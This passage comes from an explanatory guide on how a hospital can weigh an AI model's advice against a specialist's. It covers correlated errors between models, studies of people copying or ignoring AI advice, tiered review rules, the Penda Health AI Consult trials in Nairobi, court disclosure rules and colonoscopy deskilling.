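She can also include her own evidence in the calculation. Suppose that, before she considers either opinion, what she knows about the patient's dizziness gives the AI's drug a 60% probability of being the better choice. The odds in its favour are then 60 to 40, or 1.5. The two opinions multiply these odds by 143/168, or about 0.85, which gives odds of about 1.28, or a probability of 56%. Her modest evidence is enough to change the decision to the AI's drug, but she should count it this way only if neither adviser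 knew about it.

Judging the type of question well helps more than fine-tuning the weights. A hospital that always followed the specialist would be right 82% of the time. If it could tell perfectly which questions the AI had the grounding to answer, and followed the AI only on those, it would be right 87.6% of the time. Nobody can sort questions perfectly, but imperfect sorting could still provide part of that gain.

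### When the advisers make the same mistakes

The 95% figure for agreement holds only if the two advisers' errors are independent. Goldman explains why with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone. A second adviser's agreement adds support only if it is more likely when the first adviser is right than when the first is wrong.

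The AI and the specialist may have learned from the same literature. If an influential trial was misleading, both may recommend the wrong drug. The next table keeps their reliability at 79.5% and 82% but changes how often they are wrong together.

| How often both are wrong | How often they disagree | Shared answer right when they agree | AI right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% (independent errors) | 31% | 95% | 46% |
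| 10% | 18.5% | 88% | 43% |
| 18% (the AI shares every specialist error) | 2.5% | 82% | 0% |

In the last row, the doctor learns nothing useful from agreement, since the specialist alone is right 82% of the time. Shared errors make agreement less reassuring. The more reliable adviser is still the one to follow in a disagreement, because that adviser is right in more of the cases where only one is right, and shared errors increase this advantage.

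Asking another AI model may not be a reliable way to break the tie, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement between models even when both were wrong. On one set of tests, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two have no publicly stated connection. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, so choosing two of the best models may not make the second opinion more independent.

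*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four got six of the questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident in it. The sample was small, and some of the overlap could be due to chance or to flawed questions. Both studies used older models. Neither measured how often an AI makes the same errors as a human specialist, so the hospital has to estimate that from its own cases.

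According to Goldman, a second opinion can be at least partly independent if the second adviser has separate evidence or critically examines the first adviser's reasons. For question A, a pharmacist who has treated similar patients would probably be a better tie-breaker than a second model. A new laboratory result could be better still.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

The rule so far treats both mistakes as equally bad. Suppose instead that the AI recommends a drug that could cause serious bleeding if it is the wrong choice, while the specialist's drug would only work slowly if it is the wrong choice. If the first mistake is five times as bad, the doctor should choose the AI's drug only if its chance of being right is more than

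5 / (5 + 1) = 83%

No value in the simple rule's table is that high. Even when the AI's grounding is certain, it is right in only 66% of disagreements, so its opinion alone can't justify choosing the riskier drug against this specialist's advice.

If the specialist recommends the riskier drug instead, the doctor should choose the AI's safer drug as long as it has at least a 17% chance of being right. It would have a 21% chance even if the AI certainly lacked grounding, so the doctor should choose it in every row. When one mistake is this much worse than the other, it doesn't matter much whether the chance of grounding is 0.7 or 0.9.

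She may also have a third option, such as waiting a day for a test or starting with a low dose. At 46% to 54%, either drug is about as likely to be wrong as right, so a short delay may be worthwhile if the patient is stable.

### When the inputs are guesses

The rule gives precise answers from rough inputs. If the specialist's 82% comes from 100 graded cases, her true reliability could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 88%. That uncertainty alone means the chance of grounding at which the doctor should switch to the AI could be anywhere from about 0.52 to 0.95. Both 0.7 and 0.9 are inside that range, so the tests don't settle whom to follow if the chance of grounding is either of those values.

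The chance of grounding is even less certain, because it is partly the doctor's judgment. She could record her estimates and later check how often the AI was right on the questions she rated 0.7. If it was right on far fewer than 79.5% of them, her estimates were probably too high.

The specialist's reliability may also depend on the question. An unusual combination of conditions is difficult for someone who has seen only one or two such patients. If she is right only 70% of the time in those cases, the threshold for following the AI falls from 0.77 to about 0.43, and the doctor in the example should follow the AI.

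Jäger says that if one person is right 80% of the time and another 78%, we wouldn't normally call the first an authority for the second. The advisers in the example are almost as close, at 79.5% and 82%, so neither is far enough ahead to overrule the other on reliability alone.

If the hospital has enough past disagreements of the same kind, it can avoid most of these assumptions by counting how often each adviser was right. In the earlier hypothetical test, the generalist was right in 15 of the 21 cases where only one adviser was, or about 71%. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 50% to 86%.

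The doctor can run the calculation with the lowest and highest figures she finds believable. If the same drug comes out best each time, she has a reasonable basis for choosing it. If the answer changes, she should treat the disagreement as unresolved and look for new evidence or the option that is easiest to reverse. She can't use the formula for question C, about merging the wards, because neither adviser has a record on mergers.

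## Keep people from copying or ignoring the advice

A hospital can work out how much weight an AI's advice deserves, but its staff may still give it too much or too little. In some experiments, people copied wrong AI answers to questions they would otherwise have declined to answer. In others, they ignored advice that was better than their own judgment. Which mistake people make seems to depend partly on whether they have already formed their own answer before they see the advice.

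### Fewer people say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some people could also ask an AI model. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got nearly all of them wrong, so that they could separate the effect of having an AI answer from the benefit of having a correct one.

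In Study 1a, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in Study 1b the researchers showed recorded wrong answers instead. The share of declined questions was 44% without AI and 3% with it. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do above search results, and the share fell from 35% to 1%.

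In Study 2, 812 people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Half of them earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| | Declined | Right | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 17% | 28% | 30 |
| AI, no payment | 1% | 10% | 76 |
| No AI, payment | 21% | 33% | 38 |
| AI, payment | 2% | 17% | 74 |

People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up a correct answer they knew or could have reached alone.

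Payment had no clear effect on how often people declined to answer in Study 2. The researchers thought people might have forgotten the payment rule, so in Study 3 they repeated it before every question. Payment then raised the share of declined questions from 2% to 8% among people with the AI, and from 32% to 41% among people without it. It also made people consult the AI less often. But people with the AI still answered far too many questions. They got about 16% right and 76% wrong, losing 6 cents per question, compared with about half a cent for people without the AI.

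The questions were trivial and the stakes tiny, whereas a doctor choosing a drug has much more reason to hesitate. The researchers also chose the model because it failed on these questions. Stronger models such as GPT-5.5 often answered them correctly, although all three that the researchers checked got the hardest one wrong. The participants had no particular reason to expect nearly every answer to be wrong, so following the AI was less foolish than it looks in hindsight. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. For a hospital, the experiments are most relevant to questions outside the AI's domain, where it may answer just as readily and the doctor may have no answer of her own.

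### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. Their three experiments, with 1,372 people, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a famous example of such a puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

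In the first experiment, some people could consult an AI assistant, GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time. People consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without the assistant solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. They were more confident on average (77% against 65%), and receiving more wrong answers did not significantly reduce their confidence.

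Even so, people with this very unreliable assistant solved about 51% of the puzzles, slightly more than people without it. If they had kept behaving the same way, access to the assistant would have made them less accurate only if it was wrong nearly two thirds of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best policy. But people were poor at telling the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones, so they gained much less than they could have.

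People seem to copy AI advice less when they have looked at the evidence themselves. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people questions about online videos. One group had an AI assistant that was helpful for two rounds and then gave plausible wrong answers in the third. People in this group who had not watched the relevant part of the video scored 29 to 32 points lower on accuracy than similar people without AI. For those who had watched it, the gap was 5 to 9 points. People chose whether to watch, so part of this difference may be that careful people watched more. Average confidence was around 4.5 out of 5 with or without the misleading assistant.

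### Consultants and web writers

In the best-known experiment on professionals, run at Boston Consulting Group in 2023, 758 consultants did realistic tasks, some with access to GPT-4 (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*). About half the consultants developed a new shoe, from the first ideas to a press release. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that those with AI completed 12% more of the subtasks, worked about 25% faster, and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher.

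The other consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. The researchers designed the task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without a lot of human guidance. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with AI and 60% of those who had both AI and training in how to write instructions for it. The gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but the training didn't solve the problem.

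Graders who did not know the right answer also scored each recommendation for coherence and persuasiveness. The average was 5.9 out of 10 without AI, 6.9 with AI, and 7.3 with AI and training. AI raised these scores even for consultants who had picked the wrong brand. A manager who sees only the finished report is therefore less likely to notice a mistake. People will still meet questions that their model gets wrong, even though GPT-4 is long out of date and a current model might well have understood the interviews. The consultants had no obvious sign that theirs was such a question.

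Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, tested whether AI lets people do another occupation's work as well as the insiders. They asked 78 employees of IG, a British trading company, to outline and then write an article for its website. This was the normal job of the 12 web analysts in the study. The other participants were 26 marketing specialists and 40 technology specialists, such as software developers. Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, gives the average grades out of 5 for those who used AI:

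| | Outline | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 4.05 | 3.42 |

With AI, both groups of outsiders matched the web analysts at outlining, but only the marketing specialists matched them at writing. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) explains this difference using interviews with the participants. The technology specialists often made the AI's drafts worse by shortening articles, cutting phrases that sounded like marketing, and deleting the lines that invited readers to act. One data scientist, who had never written such an article, admitted that he "added random stuff to make it more 'marketing'". The groups were small, and interviews are weaker evidence than a comparison of the drafts before and after editing. Still, the technology specialists' mistake was nearly the opposite of the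 consultants', because they overrode the AI in a field where it was more capable than they were.

### Ignoring good advice

Psychologists studied advice long before AI models could give it. In a typical experiment, a person makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is the share of the distance that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

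Suppose a nurse thinks a patient has a 20% chance of returning to hospital, and the adviser says 50%. If she settles on 30%, she has given the advice a weight of (30 − 20) / (50 − 20), or one third. People usually give advice about this much weight, according to a 2006 review that Marcoccia and colleagues cite. If the adviser is about as good as she is, she would do better to move halfway, because their errors partly cancel out. The psychologist Ilan Yaniv suggested that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's.

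Marcoccia and colleagues find it striking that their participants did the opposite. But people in the older experiments had usually committed to an estimate before they saw the advice. In the film experiments they hadn't, and many probably had no idea of the answer.

People may also treat a computer's advice differently from a person's. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported algorithm aversion. Participants bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example about how well MBA students would do. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the person. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite, algorithm appreciation. When people estimated someone's weight from a photograph, they moved their estimates an average of 45% of the way toward the advice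 if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought the same advice came from other people. National security professionals relied less on the algorithm than members of the public did, which made them less accurate.

The two findings are compatible because Dietvorst's participants had watched the model fail and Logg's had not. Hospital staff could show both patterns, trusting a new AI too much until its first memorable mistake and too little afterward.

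An AI's successes may not restore that trust. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a human adviser's help. In some versions, the adviser made a mistake and an AI visibly caught it. The mistake lowered people's trust in the adviser, but the correction did not raise their trust in the AI.

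Doctors have also gained less from using a model than its performance alone would suggest. In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 US doctors written cases to diagnose. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors ignoring GPT-4's advice explains only part of this gap, because the researchers gave GPT-4 each complete case with carefully written instructions, while the doctors had no training in using it. In a later trial by the same group, on treatment rather than diagnosis, doctors with GPT-4 clearly did better than doctors without it and about as well as GPT-4 alone.

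### When people and AI do better together

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured each difference in Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports the main results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). When the person was the better judge, the combination did better than either alone (0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Compared with the better of the two, combinations also tended to do worse on decisions and better when people were creating something, such as a text.

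*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people and an AI together did worse than the AI alone at spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In another example from the meta-analysis, people identifying birds from photographs were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. People who can identify birds themselves are presumably better at noticing when the AI is wrong.

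These experiments mostly used older AI systems, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappears in the experiments from 2022 and 2023. But the newest evidence does not suggest that better models have solved the problem. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update of the meta-analysis, puts the gain over people alone at 0.53 and the loss against the better of the person and the AI at −0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, and results vary a lot between experiments. The comparison is also demanding, because researchers identify the better of the two after seeing the results, while a hospital often has to choose beforehand.

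The earlier hypothetical test for question A, about drugs for an unusual patient, shows why combining a model's judgment with a specialist's can be difficult. The generalist model got 83 of 100 cases right and the specialist got 74. In 21 cases only one of them was right, and in 15 of those it was the model. Suppose the specialist sees the model's answer and makes the final choice. If she always knew who was right, she would get 89 cases right. But to beat the model alone, she has to choose correctly in at least 16 of the 21 cases where only one of them is right. If she tosses a coin in those cases, she will get about 78 or 79 of the 100 right, which is better than working alone but worse than copying the model every time.

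### Record one's own answer first

One popular remedy for copying is to have people write down an answer before they see the AI's. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two other ways to make people think, such as having them wait for the advice. As a group, these methods reduced copying of wrong answers more than showing the AI's explanation did, but did not eliminate it. People also tended to like the most effective designs least, so busy staff may look for ways around them.

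This remedy can also make people more likely to ignore advice, as we would expect from the older experiments. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded a provisional reading first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

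A 2025 trial with 70 clinicians suggests that comparing the clinician's answer with the AI's may matter more than who answers first. The clinician and an AI each gave a diagnosis, and then the AI described where they agreed and disagreed. Accuracy was 82% when the clinician went first and 85% when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians with only conventional resources scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 90%. For question A, the doctor could note her own choice, read the AI's, and then look for the fact or assumption behind any disagreement.

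The recorded answers also let the hospital measure copying and neglect separately. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two figures for this in 2023:

- **Reliance on the AI:** of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- **Reliance on oneself:** of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept their answer.

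If the specialist in the example switches in 12 of the 15 cases where only the model was right, her first figure is 80%. If she keeps her answer in 2 of the 6 cases where only she was right, her second is 33%. She then gets 82 answers right, one fewer than the model alone. Her main problem seems to be copying, so telling her to trust the model more probably would not help much. If she kept her answer in 4 of the 6 cases instead of 2, she would get 84 right and beat the model.

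### Show doubt in words

An adviser can also warn people that it may be wrong. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most had help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still copied some of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but…" had a weaker effect, which could be due to chance.

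The researchers attached the doubt to right and wrong answers at random, so people could not use it to work out which answers to reject. It seems to have helped by making them more careful in general. If an AI is nearly always right, doubt on every answer might only make people reject good advice or learn to ignore the doubt. So the hospital should have the AI express doubt on the types of question where its graded answers were often wrong, such as those about the hospital's own wards.

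Showing the AI's reasoning is a more doubtful remedy. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that visible reasoning steps make a model seem to think like a person, which may lead people to infer broad competence from success at a narrow task. They also point out that the steps may not match how the model reached its answer, and they would discourage developers from showing them to users. The paper does not test this argument. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which reanalyses 74 studies from the 2024 meta-analysis, suggests instead that the effect of explanations may depend on feedback. Combinations of person and AI did worse than the better of the two when people saw explanations but never learned whether the answers were right. They did better when people got both explanations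 and feedback. The studies were not designed to compare these conditions, so other differences between them may explain the result.

### Show the adviser's record by type of question

Staff may also use advice better if they can see the AI's record on each type of question. In 2023 Ángel Alexander Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong tested a version of this with 225 people, using fake reviews, satellite images and birds. They gave people short descriptions of how an AI performed on particular kinds of case, such as a type of image it often got wrong. The descriptions could improve accuracy by helping people spot the AI's failures and by making them rely on it more where it was strong. This is promising because it addresses both copying and ignoring the advice, whereas expressed doubt mainly reduces trust.

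If the hospital has tested the AI on its own cases, it could show the relevant score beside each answer, such as "right on 45 of 50 questions about standard doses" or "right on 30 of 50 questions about this hospital". This may also soften the reaction to a memorable mistake, because staff would see it as one of five errors in 50 answers. Nobody seems to have tested such scores with doctors, and they could mislead if the software put a question in the wrong category.

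### Reward people for declining

In the film experiments, charging for wrong answers did little to make people with AI decline to answer. The experiments did not test larger penalties or paying people to decline.

Paying people for right answers seems to work better when they also get feedback. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong AI answers they saw, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the right ones (92% against 88%), so they had become better at telling good advice from bad. But they solved only 46% of the puzzles on which the AI was set to give a wrong answer, compared with 64% of those they did without AI. The experiment combined the money with the feedback, so we can't tell which mattered more.

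A hospital can provide this kind of feedback for question B, about readmissions, but it would come too late for question C, about the ward merger. For C, the hospital can at least make it easy for staff to decline to decide. The form for recording a decision could include "I don't know, refer to a specialist" as an ordinary option, and managers could count a justified referral as good work. This approach seems reasonable but is untested, and staff who get credit for every referral may refer too many easy questions.

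### Let people adjust the advice

Most of these remedies are for copying. One of the better-tested ways to keep people from ignoring advice is to give them some control over the result. In 2018 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model's forecasts if they could change them, even by only a few points. Tight limits on the changes worked nearly as well as loose ones, and people who could make small changes made more accurate forecasts because more of them used the model.

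This suits question B. Suppose the hospital has a formula that predicts readmissions better than its doctors do, and uses it to decide which 20 patients to call each day. Doctors could replace up to two of the 20 with patients they are worried about. A month later, the hospital could check whether the patients the doctors added were readmitted more often than the ones they removed. It would have to call both groups to make the comparison fair.

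## Write standing rules and keep them current

A hospital can't weigh the AI's advice afresh for every patient. It needs written rules that tell staff, for each type of question, when they may act on that advice and who has to look at it first. Three levels are probably enough:

- **Advice only.** Staff may read the AI's answer, but a named person makes the decision and must be able to defend it without the AI.
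- **Review first.** The AI proposes an action, and a named person approves or changes it before anyone acts.
- **Audit afterwards.** Staff act on the AI's answer straight away, and someone checks the results later.

The hospital should start each question at a strict level and move it to a looser one only when it has evidence from its own cases. It should also set rules in advance for moving a question back, because people find these harder to agree on once they depend on the AI.

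### Rules for the three questions

The numbers in this table are examples, and each hospital would have to choose its own.

| | A: Which drug? | B: Who will return? | C: Merge the wards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level** | Review first | Audit afterwards, if staff use the answer only to choose whom to call | Advice only |
| **Who may act on AI advice alone** | Nobody | The nurses who call patients after discharge | Nobody |
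| **Who must review it** | The prescribing doctor, and a pharmacist if the advisers disagree or the drug is risky | An analyst, every month | Senior nurses from both wards check the assumptions, and the chief executive decides |
| **Evidence for a looser rule** | At least as accurate as the specialist on 200 recent cases, with no dangerous errors. The pharmacist then reviews only risky drugs | Better than the current formula on thousands of past patients, then for three months on new ones. Nurses may then use it to book follow-up visits too | None for the whole question. Managers may rely on it to check rotas once it has found the known problems in old ones |
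| **What brings back a stricter rule** | One dangerous error, a new model or a new guideline | Two months of doing worse than the formula, or a new records system | Managers start citing the AI's estimate of success as a reason to merge |

For question A, the doctor's review stays even if the AI beats the specialist, because 200 cases are too few to reliably detect rare but dangerous errors. Suppose the hospital would accept one dangerous error in 1,000 prescriptions. An AI with exactly that error rate has a 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a dangerous error. The hospital would need about 3,000 clean cases before it could be fairly confident that the AI meets its limit, and finding that many patients with unusual combinations of conditions would take years.

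Question B has the loosest rule because mistakes about whom to call do little harm. If staff wanted to use the same predictions to decide who could go home, a doctor would have to review each one first.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has used an AI model under rules like these on a large scale. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who treat almost every kind of illness after three years of academic training and a one-year internship. In 2025 Penda and OpenAI studied AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during the visit. The officer makes every decision. A green tick means the tool found no problem, and a yellow bell marks advice the officer can choose to open. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but may then ignore it.

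Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. In the main part of the study, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that about 29% of visits with the tool had diagnostic errors, compared with 35% without it, and that about 49% had treatment errors, compared with 57%. Many errors therefore remained, even where the AI rated the treatment green. The doctors found treatment errors in 34% of visits where its final rating of the treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red.

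Penda spent a lot of effort fitting the tool to its clinics:

- **Local guidelines.** The instructions to the model summarised clinical guidelines, described Penda's clinics, and gave examples of what deserved each colour. After feedback from officers, Penda stopped the tool from asking for tests that the clinics did not have.
- **Timing.** Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. But by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The final version ran whenever the officer finished a section of the notes.
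- **Thresholds.** Missing vital signs, such as temperature, always triggered a red alert. Penda was more lenient about incomplete medical histories because officers were getting too many alerts about them.
- **Speed.** Staff who watched officers at work found that the tool often answered too late to be useful. Engineers cut the average wait to less than three seconds.

Even then, many officers ignored the alerts. In the first month, officers who saw the alerts left red ones unresolved almost as often as the second group, for whom the tool ran silently. Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and showed officers how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the second group. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards. Coaching probably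 helped, though officers had also had more time to get used to the tool.

The study did not show that the AI helped more patients get better. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

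*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a later randomised trial with 9,691 patients and 103 officers at Penda's 16 clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated that the AI lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a plausible range from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. They conclude that any benefit is probably modest. Experts did rate the diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when officers had the tool.

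The effect may have been small partly because officers often ignored good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57%, and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officer's choice was justified in 28%. The trial added no new incentives to use the tool.

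The 14-day limit could also miss some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest. She says she would have missed the problem on any other day and credits the tool with catching it. A specialist then confirmed a heart defect. Finding such a defect early might save a child's life without changing anything in the first two weeks. But one case cannot show how often this happens.

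### What courts require

Penda can see whether officers act on its alerts because the software records each one. A court usually can't see how a lawyer wrote a document, so several courts have asked lawyers to tell them. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), from Canada's Federal Court, requires anyone who files a document containing AI-generated content to say so in the first paragraph.

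The court received almost 28,000 filings in 2024, but its chief justice, Paul Crampton, says only three or four disclosed AI use, according to National Magazine's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*. Yet the Canadian Bar Association's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that more than half the people at a recent immigration meeting said they used AI.

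These counts are informal, and nobody knows how many filings should have included a declaration, since some lawyers who use AI don't put its text in their documents. Still, one declaration in about 7,000 filings is hard to explain unless many people are breaking the rule. Crampton has since warned that the court "won't hesitate" to make lawyers pay costs for undisclosed use (Law360 Canada, *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*).

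According to Law360 Canada, Ontario's courts instead require lawyers to certify in every factum (a written legal argument) that the authorities they cite are authentic, whether or not they used AI. The rule targets invented citations, and lawyers can follow it without admitting anything embarrassing.

England and Wales may take a similar approach. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts there, has proposed that lawyers need not declare AI use if a named lawyer takes professional responsibility for the document. For trial witness statements, however, lawyers would have to declare that they had *not* used AI to prepare them, according to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) would still allow transcription and spell checking without a declaration.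 These proposals are out for consultation.

Nobody seems to have tested whether certificates prevent more invented citations than disclosure does. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues that the US mix of disclosure orders, bans and warnings has done little to stop invented citations. It makes a case for a stricter national rule but doesn't compare courts with different rules.

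The Canadian experience gives the hospital a reason to avoid rules that depend on staff reporting their own AI use. "A pharmacist must sign off every risky drug" is easier to enforce than "tell us if you asked the AI", because the prescribing software can refuse an order that lacks the signature. The rule also catches mistakes unrelated to AI.

### When a test result expires

Both Penda studies used GPT-4o, which is long out of date. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time, not a fixed estimate of what AI can do.

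Model versions now change faster than most hospitals can run a study. Researchers comparing medical AI tools tested GPT-5.2 in February 2026 and GPT-5.5 by June. GPT-6 Astra was available by September, and the current version is GPT-6.2 Astra. A hospital that wants OpenAI's latest model has to consider a new one about every three months. If a test takes six months to plan, run and grade, OpenAI will have released a newer model before the results are ready.

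A newer model is usually better overall, but it may be worse at the particular task the hospital uses it for. In Anthropic's shop, for instance, refunds tripled in the phase with newer models. The hospital should retest after any of these events:

- **A new model or version.** A vendor may replace the model inside a product without changing the product's name. The contract should require notice and, if possible, let the hospital keep the old version until it has tested the new one.
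- **New instructions, software or documents.** While testing AI Consult, Penda found that acknowledging one red alert made the software check the next section before the officer had finished it. This produced a string of pointless alerts, although the model had not changed.
- **A change at the hospital.** Examples are a new treatment guideline, a new records system or a different mix of patients.
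- **A warning from daily use.** This could be a dangerous error or a sudden change in how often staff reject the advice. Staff may not notice a gradual decline, so these warnings can't replace regular tests.
- **Three months without a test.** The hospital should also try a leading rival at this point. Otherwise it may keep following a specialist or an older model that a newer one has overtaken.

Most retests can be small. Staff first run the new version on the same private cases as the old one and read the answers that differ, looking for dangerous errors. If the new version passes, they can run it for a few weeks in shadow mode, where nobody acts on its advice. They need a full round of blind grading only before they move a question to a looser level. They should also replace some of the cases each time, because a hospital that keeps adjusting its instructions to suit the same cases will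 get inflated results.

Hospitals could share much of this work. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician quoted by Spichak, says there is no framework for continuing to compare medical models with general ones, or with each other. Even if someone built one, each hospital would still have to run its own tests on questions that depend on its patients and wards.

### Do specialists lose their skill?

A review rule works only if the reviewer can still recognise a mistake. The best-known evidence that AI may weaken this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

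*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less focused without it.

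But the study was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have been busier and the patients different. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

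Their results with the AI switched on also raise doubts. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was still below the rate before AI arrived. The doctors may have become so much worse that the AI couldn't make up for it, but a change in the patients or the workload would explain it just as well. The researchers call their work hypothesis-generating in a reply to critics, and Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, similarly classes it as an early signal.

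A later Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

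| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

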